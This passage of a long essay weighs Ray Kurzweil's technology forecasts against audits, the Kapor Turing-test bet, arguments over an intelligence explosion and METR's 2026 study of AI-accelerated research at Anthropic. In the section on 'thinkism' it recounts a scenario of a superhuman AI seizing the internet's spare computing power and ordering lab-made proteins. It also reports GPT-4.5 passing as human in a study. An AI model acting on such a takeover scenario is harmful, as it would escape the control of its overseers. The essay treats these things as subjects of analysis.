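In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed 147 forecasts for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers still quote a success rate of 86 per cent, which counts the "essentially correct" forecasts as hits.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organised two independent audits. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people answered his call, and 42 per cent of their ratings were true or weakly true, while 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, which a colleague recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia,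 rated the forecasts more harshly.

Armstrong's later audit divided the same book's forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers sent in ratings, and 24 rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that 52 per cent of the verdicts were plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of those concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes.

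The engineer Dan Luu (2022) was stricter still. In *Futurist predictions*, he graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited to support the 86 per cent figure. He found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 with some borderline cases included.

| Judge | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147, for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
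| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, for various dates | 7% | 93% |

(In the three volunteer rows, "right" and "wrong" include weak verdicts. The missing percentages are partly correct or undecided.)

Luu thinks even Armstrong's numbers overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. They measure shares of ratings rather than of forecasts, and volunteers could skip any statement. When Luu averaged the ratings for each 2019 forecast, only 3 of the 105 averages (3 per cent) rounded to "true", against 12 per cent of individual ratings. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle when raters disagree, so it also lowers the share counted as false, from 52 per cent of ratings to 30 per cent of forecasts (32 of 105). The 3 per cent therefore mainly shows how rarely the raters agreed that Kurzweil was right. Skipping is a bigger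 problem for the 2009 audit, where Luu counted 506 ratings, about three per forecast.

### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil's usual defence is that his missed predictions come true a year or two late. This explains very little of the gap, because only 12 of his 147 forecasts rely on that defence, and he would still have 78 per cent right without them.

Most of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To argue that this was essentially correct, he imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera and a music player in their pockets and a notebook and a printer in front of them, and noted that many of these devices contain more than one computer. He also counted each core of a multi-core processor as a computer. He marked "most portable computers will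 not have keyboards" as true because cameras and music players are portable computers, though a reader in 1999 would probably have taken the phrase to mean laptops.

Kurzweil also interprets words like "common" loosely. He had predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009, and he defended the prediction by citing translation apps that went on sale late that year, one of which topped the iPhone chart in Japan. Luu, writing thirteen years later, thought speech translation was still good for little more than helping tourists get around.

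Kurzweil's score also depends on how judges divide his text into predictions. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, which makes Kurzweil half right. Someone who treated the two as a single forecast about intelligent roads would call it wrong. When three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, a judge may count one miss or four.

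None of these percentages accounts for how difficult the forecasts were. Armstrong argued that even 30 per cent is much better than chance for forecasts this specific, and he called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody knows how often such forecasts would come true by chance. Luu replied that the forecasts he marked correct were mostly safe ones, such as that there would be no economic collapse. The 2019 audit gives Luu some support, since its best-rated statement was that there would still be a human underclass. But Kurzweil also correctly predicted in 1999 that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, which was a bold claim at the time.

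Other futurists also scored poorly under Luu's grading. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business forecaster Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, though he thought Dixon much better than the rest at predicting the big picture. The people who did well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, knew one field thoroughly. Yegge got about half of his forecasts right. Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors to applying exponential growth to almost everything without looking closely at what drives it in each case.

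How well his forecasts have fared also depends on how much lateness should count against them. Kurzweil made a film in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future would have been correct, his or that of a sceptic who expected it to take centuries. The answer is clearly his, but this is an odd defence because he took up forecasting to get the timing of his inventions right, and 2045 is a claim about timing. If all his forecasts come true ten years late, the Singularity arrives in 2055, but if everything takes twice as long as he expects, his 2005 forecast for 2045 comes true in 2085.

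No single adjustment would correct all of Kurzweil's forecasts. A commenter on Armstrong's audit observed that he overestimates how much hardware and biology will change but does much better on software. Some of his early claims have also become more accurate with time. In 2010 he insisted that unmanned aircraft already dominated warfare, which was an exaggeration then but has been much closer to the truth in Ukraine since 2022.

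### Three forecasts from the 2001 essay

Kurzweil expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by 2010. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard problem. China's Tianhe-1A led the list in November 2010 at 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup>, about an eighth of the forecast. IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> when it took first place in June 2012, but no machine sustained that speed on the test until Tianhe-2 in June 2013. One critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same error, since a factor of eight is only three doublings and amounts to a short delay as long as the growth continues.

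He also expected computers to write images directly onto the retina by the end of the decade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes a 2005 talk in which he went further, saying "By 2010 computers will disappear." They would be woven into clothing, and the retinal images would provide full-immersion virtual reality. When the date came, Kurzweil pointed to displays worn by a few American army units and to laser glasses from the Japanese company NEC, and said he had never claimed such displays would be common. These examples support his forecast that the device would exist, but not his 2005 description of a world in which ordinary people no longer had visible computers.

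Kurzweil's third forecast was that computers would read and understand text on their own in the 2010s. In 2018 programs matched people's scores at answering questions about Wikipedia passages. But every answer was a phrase in the passage, and adding one misleading sentence often fooled programs of this kind. Systems that could discuss almost any text became widely available in late 2022. If discussing a text competently counts as understanding it, Kurzweil's forecast was about three years too early, though many specialists in 2001 would have expected it to take much longer. Philosophers who deny that a program can understand anything would consider the forecast wrong regardless of the date.

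### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's most important forecast, human-level machine intelligence by 2029, is the subject of a $20,000 bet. He made it in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, as the first wager on Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029, partly because a machine lacks the bodily experience that human judges could ask about. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

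Alan Turing left many details of his test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor specified their own. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, a committee of three appoints three judges and three human participants, called foils. Kurzweil and Kapor sit on the committee and together choose its third member.

1. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of conversation in a trial, and a full session has at least three trials.
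2. Each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
3. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

The computer must meet both conditions before the end of 2029. The second is demanding, because even a perfect mimic could fail it by chance if the judges found two of the people slightly more human. The candidates may lie about their lives, and the computer practically has to. The foils can't have enhanced their intelligence with machines, so Kurzweil can't win through the human-machine merger he predicts.

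In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim this as a victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

The claims became much less dubious in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a three-party version of the test. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the design, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. The judges were students and paid online volunteers, and each game lasted up to five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent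 of its games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knows internet slang. With the same instructions, they took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human in 56 per cent, which is not reliably different from chance. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

When GPT-4.5 was not given the character to play, judges took it for the human only 36 per cent of the time. This fits Kurzweil's expectation that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass. It also suggests that the judges were responding largely to style.

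The five-minute limit comes from a prediction Turing made, not from his criterion for the test. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing proposed comparing the machine with a man who pretends to be a woman, and asked whether the judge would be wrong equally often. He separately predicted that, around the year 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 did far better than that, with judges identifying it correctly only 27 per cent of the time.

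The bet's interviews last 24 times as long as those games. Suppose that GPT-4.5 could keep up its 73 per cent for two hours, and that the judges decided independently. The chance of its convincing at least two of the three would be

3 × 0.73<sup>2</sup> × 0.27 + 0.73<sup>3</sup> = 0.82

so it would probably meet the first condition. But there is little reason to think that it could. In five minutes most judges made small talk, and each game contained only a handful of messages. In two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game, or ask the same question in three different ways. Judges whom the committee has picked for the job will also know what to try. The study shows that a machine can pass for a person in a short chat with a stranger, which is less than Kurzweil needs.

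Later work has extended the result but hasn't closed this gap. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finland, which has its own language and customs, and argues that passing in one setting doesn't establish that a model would pass in others.

The bet was still open in October 2025. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, had put the question to Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. By October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 users gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. That is remarkable for a prediction that, by Kurzweil's account, critics once dismissed as wrong by centuries. Metaculus users are enthusiasts, though, and may be too quick to assume that someone will organise and pay for the test.

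### What counts as human level in 2029?

Winning the bet would once have settled the 2029 forecast, because Kurzweil treated the Turing test as a measure of the whole mind. In his 2005 book, which AI Impacts quotes, he expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s and said that this would indicate intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He argued that a machine would need everything a person has to imitate one for hours.

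Language models have made that argument harder to believe. They became fluent first, and learned to imitate people while still making mistakes no adult would make. They also surpassed nearly everyone at some difficult tasks. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. We can learn little about how intelligent such a system is from how it does in a conversation about someone's childhood.

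Kurzweil has since raised his standard. By 2024 he was describing human-level intelligence as the ability of the most skilled people in a given field, and he expected machines to reach it in most respects by 2029. In one way this is harder than passing a Turing test, since most people who could pass one are not leading experts in anything. It is also vaguer, because "most respects" lets Kurzweil decide in 2029 which exceptions matter, whereas the bet has judges, a time limit and a rule for deciding who wins. He read his 2009 forecasts generously, which is a reason to want the terms in writing beforehand.

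Changing the standard isn't necessarily an evasion. If a machine passed the bet's test tomorrow but couldn't do an accountant's job, few people would say that human-level AI had arrived, and Kurzweil would be right to want a better measure. But a pass in 2029 would then confirm only what he predicted in 2005, and not the claim he needs for the later steps of his argument, where machines take over the work of scientists and engineers.

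Forecasters have moved towards 2029, the date Kurzweil named in 1999, when almost nobody working on AI agreed with him. In October 2025, the median estimate on Metaculus for when an AI would pass a long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Users of the site also gave a 96 per cent chance of parity between human and machine intelligence before 2040. Kurzweil may still miss by some years, but he was much closer than the people who thought he was off by a century, and that matters more than whether he was right about wearable computers in 2009.

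### Nanorobots and longer lives

Kurzweil has had no comparable success in biology or nanotechnology. In 1999 he forecast that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019 and reach about 120 by 2029. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years.

The threshold of one year per year matters to Kurzweil because beyond it, a person's remaining life expectancy would grow with age. Someone who expects to live another 40 years would normally expect another 39 a year later. If medicine added more than a year in the meantime, the person would have more than 40 years left, and that number would keep rising for as long as medicine improved at that rate.

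Luu checked the starting figure and found that in 2001 life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years per year in the United States, by 0.1 among the groups that already lived longest, and by 0.3 in the world as a whole. The world figure was higher largely because poorer countries were preventing early deaths, a source of growth that runs out as such deaths become rare. It is therefore weak evidence of how far medicine can extend a long life. Kurzweil had treated a slow, roughly linear trend as a fast one and then assumed that it would accelerate.

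Growth in life expectancy slowed instead. Americans born in 2000 could expect to live about 77 years, and those born in 2023 about 78. By 2016 Kurzweil was predicting that the threshold would arrive by 2029, about eighteen years later than he had forecast fifteen years earlier.

Nanorobots matter more for the Singularity, because Kurzweil's forecast depends on billions of them connecting people's brains to computers in the 2030s. Nobody has yet put such a machine in a human brain. The nearest thing in use is the surgical implant. In January 2024 Neuralink gave its first patient a device with 1,024 electrodes, which a robot inserted through a hole in the skull. The comparison is rough because an electrode isn't a nanorobot, but going from a thousand points of contact to a billion takes twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil often cites for information technologies, that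 would take until 2044, and a new method would still have to replace the surgery.

Kurzweil argues that biology should speed up because it has become an information technology. In his account, medicine used to make linear progress because it depended on accidental discoveries, but the law of accelerating returns began to apply once scientists could read the genome. Sequencing did improve exponentially. The cost of sequencing DNA had been halving every year, and the amount of genetic data had been doubling. Yet lifespans didn't rise to match, which suggests that a shortage of genetic data was not what held them back.

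Kurzweil answers that scientists can increasingly design treatments on computers and test them on biological simulations, which also improve every year. Good simulators would shorten the search for a drug. But researchers would still have to check them against real bodies, and a trial of whether a drug lengthens life has to run until some participants have died.

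## Would greater intelligence make progress explode?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who think so fast that they get through a millennium of work in a year. He expects them first to develop technology that makes them even more intelligent. At each step he assumes that discovery speeds up as much as thought does. This leaves out the waiting that nearly all research involves, even though few experiments take as long as a trial that must wait for people to die.

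### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the assumption "thinkism". In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he agreed that a machine smarter than people might well exist by 2045, but said "not much" would happen the day after it appeared. He was responding to a scenario published by believers in the Singularity, in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding within hours and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines.

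Kelly thinks this view confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because they can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly grants that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no person would ask, and denies only that the results would be instant.

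Simple arithmetic shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for an experiment. Infinitely fast thought saves the nine months, but the tenth remains, so the project goes only ten times faster. In general, if w is the share of the time that goes on waiting, and thinking becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

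Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who reasoned in the same way in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Share of the work that is waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If waiting makes up a tenth of their work, Kurzweil's scientists make about ten years of progress in a year. For them to make even five hundred years of progress, waiting could make up only a thousandth of their work, or two hours in a 2,000-hour working year.

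Moderna's covid vaccine is a real example. In January 2020 the company and its government partners settled on a design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Faster thinking could have saved at most two days out of eleven months, although the design was quick only because researchers had already spent years on similar viruses.

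A decent reply to Kelly is that the tenfold limit applies only to a single project with fixed steps. A scientist with many projects can think about one while waiting for the others, and a large population of AI scientists could run many experiments at once. More projects would then finish each year, even if none finished sooner. Working in parallel helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as in much of medicine.

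Better thinkers might also need fewer experiments. The best example is protein folding, the problem in the scenario that Kelly mocked. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. But it could replace many experiments only after it had been trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

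The biological simulations that Kurzweil hopes for would need such experiments too. Kelly's argument is therefore strong for ageing, but much weaker where the experiment is itself a computation. Mathematicians almost never have to wait for physical experiments, and AI researchers test most of their ideas on computers.

### The complexity brake

Research can also slow down because the problems get harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this argument in MIT Technology Review in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. They concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045.

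They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying and had cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's main argument against the brake is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. He estimates that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half describe the brain. Specifying each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections with a single byte would take four million times that much information. The brain must therefore repeat a limited number of designs many times, with learning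 supplying the rest of the detail.

Kurzweil is right that the genome can't specify every connection, but a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The equations that govern the weather fit on a page, and nobody can use them to forecast next month's rain. The genome also relies on the chemistry of a living cell to carry out its instructions, much as a cake recipe relies on an oven. In 1986, researchers published the wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 neurons, and decades later they were still struggling to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it.

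AI made its greatest advances before neuroscience had explained how the brain works. Language models are loosely based on neurons, but engineers got their abilities by training them on enormous amounts of text, which is closest to Allen and Greaves's option of building from scratch. The complexity brake therefore slowed AI less than they expected, though Kurzweil had also expected most of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. The brake could still undermine his predictions for the 2030s, because connecting nanobots to the neocortex would require detailed knowledge of the brain that engineers didn't need to build language models.

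### Does software keep up?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped create virtual reality, had attacked the software step a decade earlier. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), he pointed out that programs don't improve the way chips do. Large programs tend to become slower and more bloated as hardware gets better, and they stay full of errors, so a computer with the capacity of a brain might just run a bad program very fast.

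Kurzweil replied on the same website, Edge, in *One Half an Argument*. He complained that people stop counting an ability as AI once machines have it, so sceptics can always point to whatever machines still can't do. His standard example of improving software is speech recognition, once his own business. In 1985 a $5,000 program recognised a thousand words, and the speaker had to pause after each one. By 2000 a $50 program recognised a hundred thousand words in continuous speech.

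Some of that improvement came from faster processors, so it doesn't show how much the software improved. Kurzweil used a better example against Allen. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had studied a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-millionfold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

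The two examples are strong evidence that algorithms can improve as fast as chips, but they do little to answer Lanier's complaint, which was about large, unreliable programs rather than single, well-defined calculations. Machine learning later gave Kurzweil a better reply. Developers of a language model write a fairly short program, and training then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. More computing power for training usually produces a better model, so better hardware now improves software, although the models still make mistakes that their developers can't easily find.

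### A mind and its tools

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks a machine can't get far by redesigning its own mind. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence depends on body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and a child who grew up without language or culture would not become a scientist. Most of what people can do comes from other people and from the books, notation and machines that civilisation has accumulated over thousands of years. A brain that designed a better brain would improve one part of this system, and the other parts would then limit what the better brain could do.

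Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the brain still makes an enormous difference. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home, with the same tools and teachers as a child, doesn't learn physics. A new AI can also use what civilisation has already produced. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, and they can use existing software. But laboratories, factories and trained technicians are much harder to copy than text, so Chollet's objection still applies to the physical side of research, where Kelly's objection is also strongest.

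Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since scientists use each generation of instruments and theories to make the next. By his account, science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this idea with data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. They measured that effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.

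"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is best known for its result on Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year, to an eighteenth of its earlier level. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

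These findings are strong evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that a given amount of computing and knowledge always produces new knowledge at the same rate. They also agree with the diminishing returns implied by his own price data. There were between 21 and 22 doublings in the 43 years, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took, on average, about 14 per cent more effort than the one before.

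That last number also gives fairly good support to the case for an explosion. Suppose machines did all the research on chips. Each time computing power per dollar doubled, the same budget would pay for twice as many machine researchers. The next doubling would need only 14 per cent more effort, so it would take a little over half as long as the one before. Human research can't speed up this way because the number of human researchers doesn't double whenever chips improve.

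The argument's weak point is its assumption that machines do all the research work. If people, factories or slow experiments still do some essential part of it, doubling the number of machine researchers doesn't double research effort. Explosive progress also looks much less likely in the wider economy than in chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling the economy's productivity takes roughly an eightfold increase in research effort.

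The philosopher David Thorstad uses such evidence to challenge Good's intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). A machine that can design a better one is not enough to cause an explosion, because the improvements might shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

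Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, that physics limits hardware, and that performance often improves much more slowly than computing power grows. Each doubling of a chess program's speed, for example, adds roughly the same number of rating points, so steady progress requires exponentially more computing power. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as the intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that its philosophical defenders, including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't provided it.

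The argument from slow improvement depends on how improvement is measured. A chess player with a 400-point rating lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and with an 800-point lead, about a hundred. The same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in that ratio. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so it's hard to say which description is right. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for evidence, some of which appeared in 2026.

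### What happened when AI joined AI research

AI research is the most likely place for an explosion to start, because its experiments run on computers and its product is better AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It published the results that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

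In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

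METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing used to train the models, didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

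The headline result is less secure than it appears. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check much of the finding.

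Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR had good reason to treat the polls as very weak evidence, because people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes METR's 2025 experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with them. The tools have improved much since then, but people may not have got better at judging their own speed.

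Even if the employees were right, a 12-fold gain for individuals could mean only a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's law, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the overall speed. Doing that 55 per cent infinitely fast would make the whole only 2.2 times faster. For a much larger gain, AI would have to take over more kinds of work.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement,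 in which AI designs its successors without human help, less than a year away. He acknowledged that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump and no other change of pace.

The economist Noah Smith collects arguments on both sides in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* The technology writer Ramez Naam cites OpenAI data as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and argues that each improvement in AI brings a smaller speed-up than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that every unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where programs went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems in about three years. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50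 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would think ten times faster and work around the clock.

Patel's figure is Kurzweil's argument on a smaller scale and needs the same correction. If a tenth of the work is waiting for training runs to finish, thinking 50 times faster yields about 8.5 times the progress, which would still be an enormous change. But a doubling of pace, measured over one year at one company, can't show whether the pace will keep rising. Progress will explode only if each new generation of AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down.

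### When computing gets cheap

An explosion in AI research would be Kurzweil's Singularity only if it transformed the rest of life. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the Australian economist John Quiggin explained why it might not. He reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after a new debate about AI and economic growth reminded him of it.

Quiggin argued that people who spend their lives on computers overestimate how fast everything else is changing. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but he had waited six weeks for the book to reach him from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship. The average American was spending more time driving to work and the shops than a generation earlier. Kurzweil's answer is that slow transport won't matter once people can send their minds at the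 speed of light and assemble goods on the spot. That would solve the problem, but it relies on technologies that nobody has built.

The economic argument is about how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1 per cent. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), Quiggin explained that computing's share of the economy rises as it gets cheaper if the elasticity is above one, and falls if it is below one. Suppose the price drops a hundredfold:

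| Elasticity | Computing that people buy | What they spend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | A tenth as much |
| 1 | 100 times as much | The same |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as much |

The share of income spent on computing limits how much further price cuts can help. If a country spends 4 per cent of its income on computing and its people want no more than they already have, halving the price frees 2 per cent of income for other things. The next halving frees only 1 per cent, and making computing completely free would save 4 per cent in total. Spending on everything else limits the gain here, just as waiting time did for the waiting scientist.

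Above an elasticity of one, computing takes up more and more of the economy, and its rapid progress raises the average. Quiggin noted that progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990, at least for the kinds that can be digitised. A few years of such growth across the whole economy, he wrote, "would make most current economic calculations irrelevant". He thinks cheaper computing isn't enough to bring about a singularity, though he doesn't rule one out.

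When Quiggin (2026) reposted the argument in November, he observed in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the elasticity had been close to one for decades, which had kept information technology's share of the economy broadly constant. Super-intelligent agents could change that and let AI take over the economy. Or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they are, in which case investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a little more plausible but said no one could tell for sure.

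Smith draws a similar lesson from electrification and computer-controlled machinery. A technology usually changes a line of work quickly once it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then the burst of growth ends. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities". But he also expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, with or without an explosion, and thinks robotics and other physical work will follow. If he's right, the slow parts of the economy that Quiggin's argument relies on will shrink. That depends on machines getting good at driving, building and nursing, which faster AI research doesn't guarantee.

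## Is human thought the kind of thing a computer can copy?

People learn skills such as driving and nursing mostly by practice and can't fully put them into words. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this was true of nearly everything people do well. From the 1960s on, he argued that AI researchers had misunderstood what thinking is, and in 2012 he applied the argument to the Singularity.

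### Rules and facts

Dreyfus was attacking the old idea that understanding a subject means having a theory of it. Such a theory consists of basic elements, which mean the same thing in every context, and rules for combining them. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, traced this idea from Socrates and Plato through Descartes and Leibniz to the first AI programs. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning". Leibniz hoped to break every concept down into simple parts and give each one a number.

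The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this philosophy into a research programme. They proposed that a machine that manipulates symbols by formal rules has everything it needs for general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence must be such a machine. By 1956 their programs could solve simple puzzles and prove theorems in logic. Simon announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create.

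In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that students from MIT's AI laboratory used to tell him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence for over 2,000 years and that AI researchers were now succeeding. When he evaluated Newell and Simon's work in 1963, he found that they had borrowed most of their ideas from philosophers.

He preferred Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, twentieth-century philosophers who described what people do when absorbed in a familiar task. Someone leaving a room normally just goes out, without identifying an object as a door, recalling that doors open, and inferring that this one will. Similarly, people who know a city well not only know more facts about it but also see its streets differently, because experience has changed what they notice.

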